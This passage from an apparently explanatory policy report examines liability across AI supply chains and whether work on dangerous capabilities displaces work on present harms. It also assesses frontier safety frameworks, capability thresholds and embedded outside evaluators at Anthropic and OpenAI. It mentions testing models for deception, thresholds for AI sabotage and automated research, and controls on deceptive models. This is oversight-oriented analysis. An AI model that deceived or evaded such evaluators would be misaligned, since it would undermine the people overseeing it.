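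The test gives a very different result for the model's ability to break into computers. The developer can discover this ability before release and can limit access or close an attacker's account. The attacker probably cannot pay for the damage to a hospital. The screening company has no sensible role here, which supports the Knight Institute researchers' view that deployers should concentrate on their own uses. The hospital still has to fix its known weaknesses, because it can find and repair them more easily than any developer could.

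Companies can still dispute which of them is responsible. A screening company and a developer may both be able to prevent the same error, in which case the duty could go to the one that can do so at the lower cost, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the "least cost avoider". A fault that appears only when their products are combined may be impossible for anyone to foresee.

### When everyone shares a duty

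The obvious objection to dividing duties is that each company will expect another to do the work, and some evidence suggests that people in the industry already think this way. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many accepted that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was somebody else's job. One who worked on general methods compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer turns the pipe into gun barrels, and said, "I didn't make the gun." Another, who worked on machine translation, held the client who deployed the system responsible for any bias.

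Engineers nearer the end of the chain felt they had more control, but they also passed responsibility on. A technical lead whose company sold virtual reality services to defence clients said that programme managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye" to some social questions.

Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts, and their interviews show how engineers think but don't measure how often harm results. Among the exceptions they found was an engineer who watched a client's videos of garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the "object tracking" her team was supposed to build would report people for resting. The team kept postponing the project until the client went away. She could act because she had seen how the system would be used, which the division of labour usually prevents engineers from seeing.

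Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains don't divide into separate modules, each with its own maker, as engineers like to think software does. If so, one company's fault may be hard to separate from another's, even though the people involved feel responsible only for their own part.

Naming one company for each task, as in the table, answers part of the objection but does not deal with faults that arise between tasks. For those, the law could make one company answer to the victim first and let it recover money from the others later. In the rental example, the best candidate is the screening company, because it chose the model, combined it with tenant records and sold the result. The applicant could then bring her claim without first working out which company made the mistake.

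A first remedy is to create duties that companies cannot remove by contract. European data protection law offers some experience of this. It gives most duties to a "controller", the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, and fewer to a "processor", which follows the controller's instructions. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI suppliers typically call themselves processors in their contracts, even where they use customers' data to improve their own services. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that the facts outweigh the contract in deciding a company's role. But this rule helps only after somebody sues or investigates, and suppliers have kept writing the same terms, so it seems to work better in court than as a deterrent.

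Joint responsibility has a similar record. The court has ruled that several organisations can be controllers of the same data, and that using another company's platform does not free them from responsibility. However, it generally does not hold organisations responsible for stages of processing they do not influence. Joint controllers are also supposed to agree on who does what, but Cobbe and colleagues question how they could when they may not know about each other.

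Joint and several liability, which a16z opposes, would not depend on any such agreement, but the victim would still have to prove that a company was liable. A review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, so the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. A developer that had to pay for its customers' mistakes might also supervise those customers better, but it could instead refuse to serve small companies.

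Record-keeping would support both remedies. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal called "reviewability", which means recording relevant information at every stage, starting with the decision to use an algorithm. For a rejected applicant, the useful records would be the version of the model, each company's instructions to it, the court and credit data, the score, the cut-off and what the landlord did. With these records, a court could see at which stage a dismissed eviction case had led to a low score.

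A company also cannot be sure which records to keep if the accountability horizon prevents it from knowing who may later ask for an explanation. Under EU law, people can ask who has received their data, but a company that does not know the recipients can name general categories instead. Customer checks would help, although Cobbe and colleagues expect them to reveal only one or two steps of the chain.

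No measurements yet show that these remedies reduce harm in AI supply chains. The evidence consists mostly of court rulings, legal argument and interviews, and Cobbe and colleagues deliberately offered no concrete proposals. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026) describes the documentation of relationships between companies as still relatively underdeveloped. Until researchers know which companies supply which services, they will find it hard to compare supply chains that have these duties with those that don't.

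## Does attention to capabilities displace attention to present harms?

Companies need staff to test models for dangerous capabilities and to check tenant scores, and legislators need time to write rules for both. Critics of capability-based classification fear that the work on dangerous capabilities takes staff and time that would otherwise go to helping people like the rejected tenant.

Attention to capabilities displaces attention to present harms only if present harms would otherwise have received more. Suppose research on AI hacking grows from ten papers a year to a hundred while research on tenant screening stays at fifty. Hacking now makes up a much larger share of the research, but perhaps nobody stopped studying tenant screening. If tenant-screening research instead falls to thirty papers, some researchers may have switched to studying AI hacking, or a funder may have lost interest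 in housing for unrelated reasons.

Attention may also work differently for individuals and institutions. Individual attention is what people notice and worry about, and someone reading the news can worry about hacking and unfair rejections at the same time. Institutional attention is where an organisation puts its staff, money and time. A committee with time for one AI bill this year has to choose between these problems, even if all its members care about both.

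### The distraction argument

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The line drew a reply, *Big bang, low bar*, but critics had mostly made the case in editorials, blogs and interviews, without spelling out its steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out formally. On their reconstruction, critics believe that talk of existential risk has four effects:

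- it increases hype about AI and investment in it
- technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- political leaders concentrate their bills on AI that may exist later

A further premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

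Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains the growth better than fear of AI does, since it excited investors and alarmed other people at about the same time. They add that some of the money could pay for work on present harms.

They accept that AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that tobacco and energy executives were too, usually while playing down the risks of their products. Wealth and existing influence may therefore be enough to explain this prominence. That explanation is reasonable, but a company that calls its own product dangerous may also gain standing as the expert on the danger.

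There is less evidence on what companies talk about. Swoboda and colleagues mention two cases. In 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. Neither case is good evidence of what companies usually talk about. Pichai did not choose his subject, because he was responding to a public scandal.

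As evidence about political leaders, they cite Newsom, who signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that politicians can act on present harms while other people discuss catastrophe, but not whether the same politicians would have done more without that discussion.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the four effects lead to distraction, because attention and resources are not always fixed. Worry about one large risk may lead people to consider others. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction, so a developer might have to choose which problem to work on.

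They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. That fairly describes the evidence they reviewed, but it doesn't show that no distraction occurs. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so readers may want to check the examples themselves.

The argument also addresses only existential risk. Even if talk of extinction did distract people from present harms, critics would still have to show that testing a model's hacking ability has the same effect.

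### What people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

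Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in the writing would not affect the ratings.

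The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi do not report that comparison.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
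| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. Participants in Study 3 still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

One result fits the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. But this narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested, and the larger Study 3 found a small rise instead. Study 3's figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is still possible. If headlines do distract readers, the effect is probably small.

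Participants in the experiments answered immediately after reading five headlines, whereas real coverage lasts for months. They also rated each risk separately, so they could score every risk highly, while an institution with a fixed budget cannot give every risk high priority. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret the experiments as evidence that attention to capabilities does not distract individuals from present harms, but leave open how it affects funding, regulation and institutions' agendas.

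Bender, Gebru and their colleagues worried about who is held responsible for harm, and Hoes and Gilardi also did not ask participants about this. A reader could remain just as worried about bias but blame the technology instead of the company that sold it.

### What researchers publish

Displacement is more plausible among researchers, who can work on only a limited number of projects. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%). The number of ethics papers, which cover bias, privacy and other harms to people, rose from 318 to 1,213, but their share of the total stayed between 5% and 7%.

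Silva and Oduro argue that safety now overshadows ethics. Their figures show that safety has overtaken ethics, but they are weaker evidence that safety displaced it, because the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled. The conferences also accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so they could accept more papers on safety without accepting fewer on bias.

The best evidence for displacement in their data comes from the seven general conferences on machine learning and language processing. Ethics fell to 4.2% of papers there in 2025, while safety reached 6.4%. These conferences have more prestige and influence than specialist ones, so a falling share there could matter even if the number of papers is growing. No one knows what share ethics would have had without the boom in safety research.

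Research on bias also grew fastest while public talk of existential risk was spreading, which is awkward for the distraction argument. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examined 692 papers on bias and found a sharp increase in 2022 and 2023, reaching 145 papers in 2023. The spread of large language models probably encouraged both trends, so their timing cannot settle whether attention to one displaces attention to the other.

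Most of the safety papers had little to do with capability thresholds. Silva and Oduro found that 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, deceptive models or methods for controlling them. If safety did crowd out ethics at these conferences, capability testing is very unlikely to have been the main cause. However, Silva and Oduro did not include company reports, where much of that testing appears.

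Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this gap comes from their definitions, because they normally counted research on social bias in language models as ethics. As a check that does not depend on these labels, they looked at 254 papers focused on race and found that only three described racial harm as a safety problem. The rest included papers showing that filters for toxic language treat speakers of African American English unfairly. Developers install such filters for safety, so a safety measure is causing a present harm that safety researchers have good reason to study.

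*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics as a struggle over scarce attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,555 papers from the two fields on how far each engaged with the other field, and they classed 95.4% as disengaged. Researchers who engage so little with the other field are unlikely to drop a study of tenant screening to work on biological weapons, but a funder can still move money between the fields, and a student can choose which to join. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not measure either effect, so they assume that the fields compete for funding without showing it.

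### What companies study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The companies increasingly focused on work before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended. The universities came to do most of the research on ethics and bias.

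Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These papers made up 4% of the companies' research on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. After adjusting for how many of a paper's authors worked at each institution, Strauss and colleagues counted 8 company papers on misinformation and 53 from universities. None of the papers on how AI influences behaviour addressed addiction or users' relationships with chatbots.

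The difference between 4% and 6% is modest, and university researchers, who have no model to sell, also wrote mostly about other things. The keyword search is also crude. It counts papers that merely use financial data, and only 18% of the matches for finance were safety papers. The keywords include "hiring" but no word for housing, so the search could easily miss a study of tenant screening.

If the companies' shift is real, there are at least two possible explanations. Strauss and colleagues put much of the blame on commercial incentives. A company's records of how people use its products might reveal bias or manipulation, and publishing them would invite lawsuits. They also blame the philosophy of existential risk, because it treats the model itself as the source of danger and, they say, much alignment and evaluation research grew out of it. This second explanation is close to the critics'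 complaint about capability-based classification. Strauss and colleagues did not test the two explanations against each other.

The companies published 24 papers on hallucinations and other errors, more than a third of their high-stakes total, compared with about an eighth for the universities. This difference favours the commercial explanation, because customers complain when a model makes things up and a company can profit from fixing it. Concern about extinction would not obviously lead companies to study hallucinations while neglecting misinformation. Both causes could contribute, but to the extent that commercial incentives explain the shift, abolishing capability thresholds would not bring back the research on bias.

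### What developers report when they release a model

A developer's research papers may differ from what it reports about its own products. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, along with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
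- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A report scored 0 on a subject it did not cover, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Reports by developers averaged 0.77, and reports by outsiders averaged 2.64.

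That comparison is too harsh on developers. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so the outside studies in the bias data all had something to report on bias. A developer's release report counted even if it left bias out, as 125 of the 186 did. The published averages imply that the 61 reports that covered bias scored about 2.1, so developers' main failing on bias was leaving it out. Omission was also the main failing on data and moderation work, which 92% of the reports left out.

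Combining their quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models, gives these scores by year:

| Release date | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| January to September 2025 | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

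Some of the decline may come from a change in which developers released models, but Reuel and colleagues also found a decline within individual companies. Meta reported in detail on bias for OPT and its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. The decline was uneven. The average score for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, when developers released 11 of the models.

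Reporting on environmental costs collapsed, while reporting on sensitive content fell much less. If capability tests had drawn staff from all other testing, one would expect the scores to fall by similar amounts. So although companies began publishing capability thresholds in 2023, the timing seems to be weak evidence of displacement.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models, and the explanations they quote are mostly about reputation, politics and cost. One interviewee called bias "not a priority right now" and said the company played it down because of the political climate. Another said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. By one account, evaluations often go ahead only if they help people adopt the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator. Sensitive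 content gets more attention partly because an offensive chatbot embarrasses the company that made it. Ten interviews is a small sample, and staff may not know why their managers cut something, but these accounts fit the commercial explanation better than the distraction argument.

Reuel and colleagues' data cannot show whether capability tests replaced the missing evaluations, because the study left those tests out. It covered seven subjects and excluded reports on others, such as biosecurity, from evaluators like AISI, METR and Apollo Research. A company that stopped reporting on bias would have the same scores whether it doubled its testing for biological weapons or cut that too. It might also have kept testing for bias but stopped publishing the results.

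Other evidence suggests that developers often say little about misuse too. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), malicious use made up 4% of the risks that developers named in model cards, the documents that accompany a model. It made up 17% of the risks that researchers named and over 22% of the harms in a database of real incidents, which include deepfake scams. If dangerous capabilities dominated developers' documents in general, misuse should appear in them far more often.

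A frontier safety framework can also cover discrimination. Silva and Oduro note that most leave it out, but that NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use. Omitting discrimination is therefore a choice that a company can explain or change.

### Budgets and legislative agendas

A rejected tenant could be hurt most if the displacement happens in government, because a legislature can give her rights that no company would offer. The evidence for this displacement is mostly examples. Silva and Oduro say that political attention has shifted from present harms to catastrophe, and cite laws on advanced models that California and New York adopted in 2025. Those laws show that legislators added rules about capabilities, but showing a shift would also require knowing which bills on housing, hiring or policing failed to get time as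 a result.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses in 2026, but the delay alone does not show that attention to capabilities was the cause, since companies had financial reasons to want it.

The UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasised catastrophe, is a better example for the critics. Swoboda and colleagues reply that summits specialise, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. But governments hold separate, regular meetings on habitat loss, so the comparison works only if they also hold a separate meeting on present AI harms.

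Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving funding and that public interest in the subject had held steady or grown. The findings were reassuring in 2023, but the analysis covers only the beginning of the growth in safety research that Silva and Oduro measured.

### A study that could detect displacement

To detect displacement, researchers would have to measure attention to capabilities and to present harms in the same institutions. They would also need an event that increased attention to capabilities for reasons unrelated to present harms. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its Mythos model's cyber abilities is a good candidate because it was unrelated to housing or bias.

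Suppose some legislative committees deal with both cybersecurity and consumer protection, and others with consumer protection alone. Researchers could count each committee's hearings in the year before the announcement and the year after. With invented figures, the averages might be:

| Hearings per committee | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present AI harms, committees covering both subjects | 10 | 8 | −2 |
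| Present AI harms, consumer protection committees | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| AI capabilities, committees covering both subjects | 2 | 8 | +6 |

The consumer protection committees held one more hearing on present harms after the announcement than before, and this is used to estimate the change that would have happened without the announcement. The committees covering both subjects held two fewer, so the estimated displacement is three hearings (−2 − 1 = −3). The committees covering both subjects also held six more hearings on capabilities, so an estimated one hearing on present harms was lost for every two added on capabilities. If both groups had held one more hearing on present harms, the estimated displacement would be zero, regardless of the number of hearings on capabilities.

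This method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which researchers could partly check by comparing the groups over several earlier years. They would also have to watch for work moving between committees. If a busy committee sent its tenant-screening bill to a consumer protection committee, the method would count a loss for one and a gain for the other, even though the bill still got its hearing. Counting hearings across the whole legislature would reveal this.

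A first test for companies could use the data that Reuel and colleagues have already released. Researchers could score the same 186 reports for tests of hacking, biological weapons and similar abilities. If attention to capabilities displaces attention to present harms, a company's score for bias should fall as its score for capability tests rises. If commerce or politics explains the decline, developers that publish no capability tests should have cut their reporting on bias too. Published reports leave out unpublished work, so a stronger study would need data on staff hours and budgets. Companies seldom disclose these, and a regulator might have to demand them.

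Such a study should also count different present harms separately, because they may compete for attention. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that companies and technical researchers have neglected addiction, lost skills and mental health in favor of other AI risks. A single total for "present harms" could stay level even if one of them stopped receiving attention.

Finally, researchers could record who has to answer questions at each hearing. A legislature might hold as many hearings on AI as before but summon developers instead of landlords and screening companies. Counting hearings would miss that change, which is the one that matters most to critics who say that capability-based classification hides deployers.

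## Do capability thresholds bind the companies that write them?

Supporters of capability thresholds say they make developers answerable before anyone suffers harm. But a threshold that nobody outside the company can enforce is only a plan that the company may not keep. OpenAI's pause on some internal use of Astra in August 2026 shows that such plans can change what a company does, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided on the pause itself.

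### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is a useful example because Anthropic describes its decision-making in more detail than most developers do.

To set a threshold, a company starts with a threat. Anthropic, for instance, worries that a well-funded team could design and release a new biological weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of the specialist.

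Anthropic does not commit to particular tests for its thresholds. It says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed one. Instead, its staff collect test results and other evidence in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months with sensitive parts removed. For a model past the weapons threshold, Anthropic promises safeguards such as filters that block dangerous answers, controls on which trusted users can bypass the filters, and protection against theft of the model.

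To decide whether its safeguards are good enough, Anthropic has its experts draft the Risk Report and their colleagues criticise it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two "will make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and of any plans to release a model or develop it further. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

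The same two executives propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Employees and an outside reviewer provide some checks on them. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, the outside reviewer examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

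Anthropic guarantees a full outside review of a Risk Report only when two conditions are met. The company must have concluded that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version of the report must omit too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves. The trust can also request a review. Without such a request, Anthropic could underestimate a model and so avoid the review that might have exposed the mistake. Anthropic has voluntarily invited more scrutiny than it guarantees.

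### How 12 frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers, from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave equal weight to four subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. A phrase such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm promise.

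| Company | Overall | Risk analysis, including acceptable risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
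| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |

The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding, since the nuclear industry has had decades to develop its methods. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies already promise. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. The governance gap is the hardest to excuse, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without any scientific advance. Yet the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

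Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. This supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that capability thresholds lack a stated tolerance for risk. The standard was not especially harsh, because one criterion allowed a company to describe a scenario instead of giving a figure.

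Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies' own use than as a way to hold companies to account. Their evidence supports this as a judgement about the documents, but a company may do more or less than it has written down. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. They also scored whether a framework contained a provision, not how good the provision was, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set far too high. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

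The scores are also becoming outdated. The researchers have updated their text to mention that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but they still score Anthropic on the version from May 2025. The new policy might score higher because Anthropic's trust can now request outside reviews, or lower because other commitments are looser.

### Which harms the frameworks cover

Nine of the 12 frameworks cover between two and four kinds of risk, usually from this list:

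- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over AI, including AI that automates AI research

Google DeepMind's is the only one that covers all four. A typical framework therefore omits most of the harms that critics of capability-based classification emphasise:

- discrimination, which NVIDIA and Cohere do include
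- mistaken decisions about individuals, such as a wrongly rejected tenant
- leaks of private data
- environmental damage
- poor working conditions for the people who label data

Even dangerous abilities can fall outside a framework. Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The imaginary model in the rental example, which can break into well-protected computers, would cross one of OpenAI's thresholds but might cross none of Anthropic's. Anthropic can still discuss cyberattacks in its Risk Reports.

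An omission is easier to challenge when the company explains it, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for doing so. Cohere said it left out nuclear risks and AI that copies itself because research on them was still immature. OpenAI and Meta listed conditions that a risk must meet, such as being plausible, measurable and severe, but did not explain why the risks they left out fail to meet them. Wrongful rejections by landlords, for example, are plausible and measurable. A company might answer that they are not severe enough or that courts can correct them, which would give critics a specific claim to dispute.

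### How companies have changed their thresholds

Anthropic's changelog shows that the company has rewritten its thresholds for AI that acts or does research on its own. The 2023 policy had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing but no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically. That month it also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It split that threshold in two in March 2025 and has revised it several times in 2026.

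A model now crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely. In the July version, Anthropic clarified that a dramatic contribution from AI is not enough if the overall pace stays level. For example, if a shortage of computing power would have halved the rate of progress and AI tools restored it, the threshold would not be crossed, even though progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools.

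Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace of improvement may continue without accelerating. That definition is sensible, and the changelog lets outsiders examine it. But outsiders learned of the change only after Anthropic had decided on it, a week before 15 July, the date of the models assessed in its August Risk Report.

The more important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It had previously committed to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be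 less safe.

The argument has some force, but every developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, nobody's threshold stops anything. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead or if all its leading competitors can show strong safety measures, but it decides whether those circumstances apply. Otherwise, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, the company can announce in a Risk Report that the industry's risks are unacceptably high and still go ahead. That would at least warn the public, which is useful but weaker than the earlier commitment.

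Anthropic has also dropped the figures that defined "catastrophic" in its 2023 policy. The word now refers generally to the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence. The criticism that frameworks leave catastrophe undefined is therefore more justified for the current policy than for the first.

xAI's case is more troubling. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. xAI had not formally adopted the draft, so it broke no final commitment, but the thresholds disappeared just when they would have mattered.

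### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test models mainly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise during internal use. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo itself tests models for deceptive behaviour, but here it largely agrees with critics of model testing such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who made a similar point about safety in 2024.

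In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received workspace, equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

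METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but argued that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told readers of the public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public version sounded more certain, though both may have been honest.

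METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers trying to judge which side is right can see those conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy, although the policy has further conditions and Anthropic decides whether they are met.

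Some critics doubt that METR could ever be a real check on Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, though the November disagreement is some evidence that it is not too close. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has, is harder to answer. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal powers, and a bank cannot dismiss them because it dislikes a report.

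### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is more limited than Altman's promise suggested. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

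Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and manipulation. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, which removes one reason to please the company, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused. It controls its own report, but OpenAI can see the text in advance and request redactions.

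Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. Apollo's argument for putting evaluators inside companies was largely about such models, so this restriction removes much of the public benefit. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can influence the company in ways Transluce cannot.

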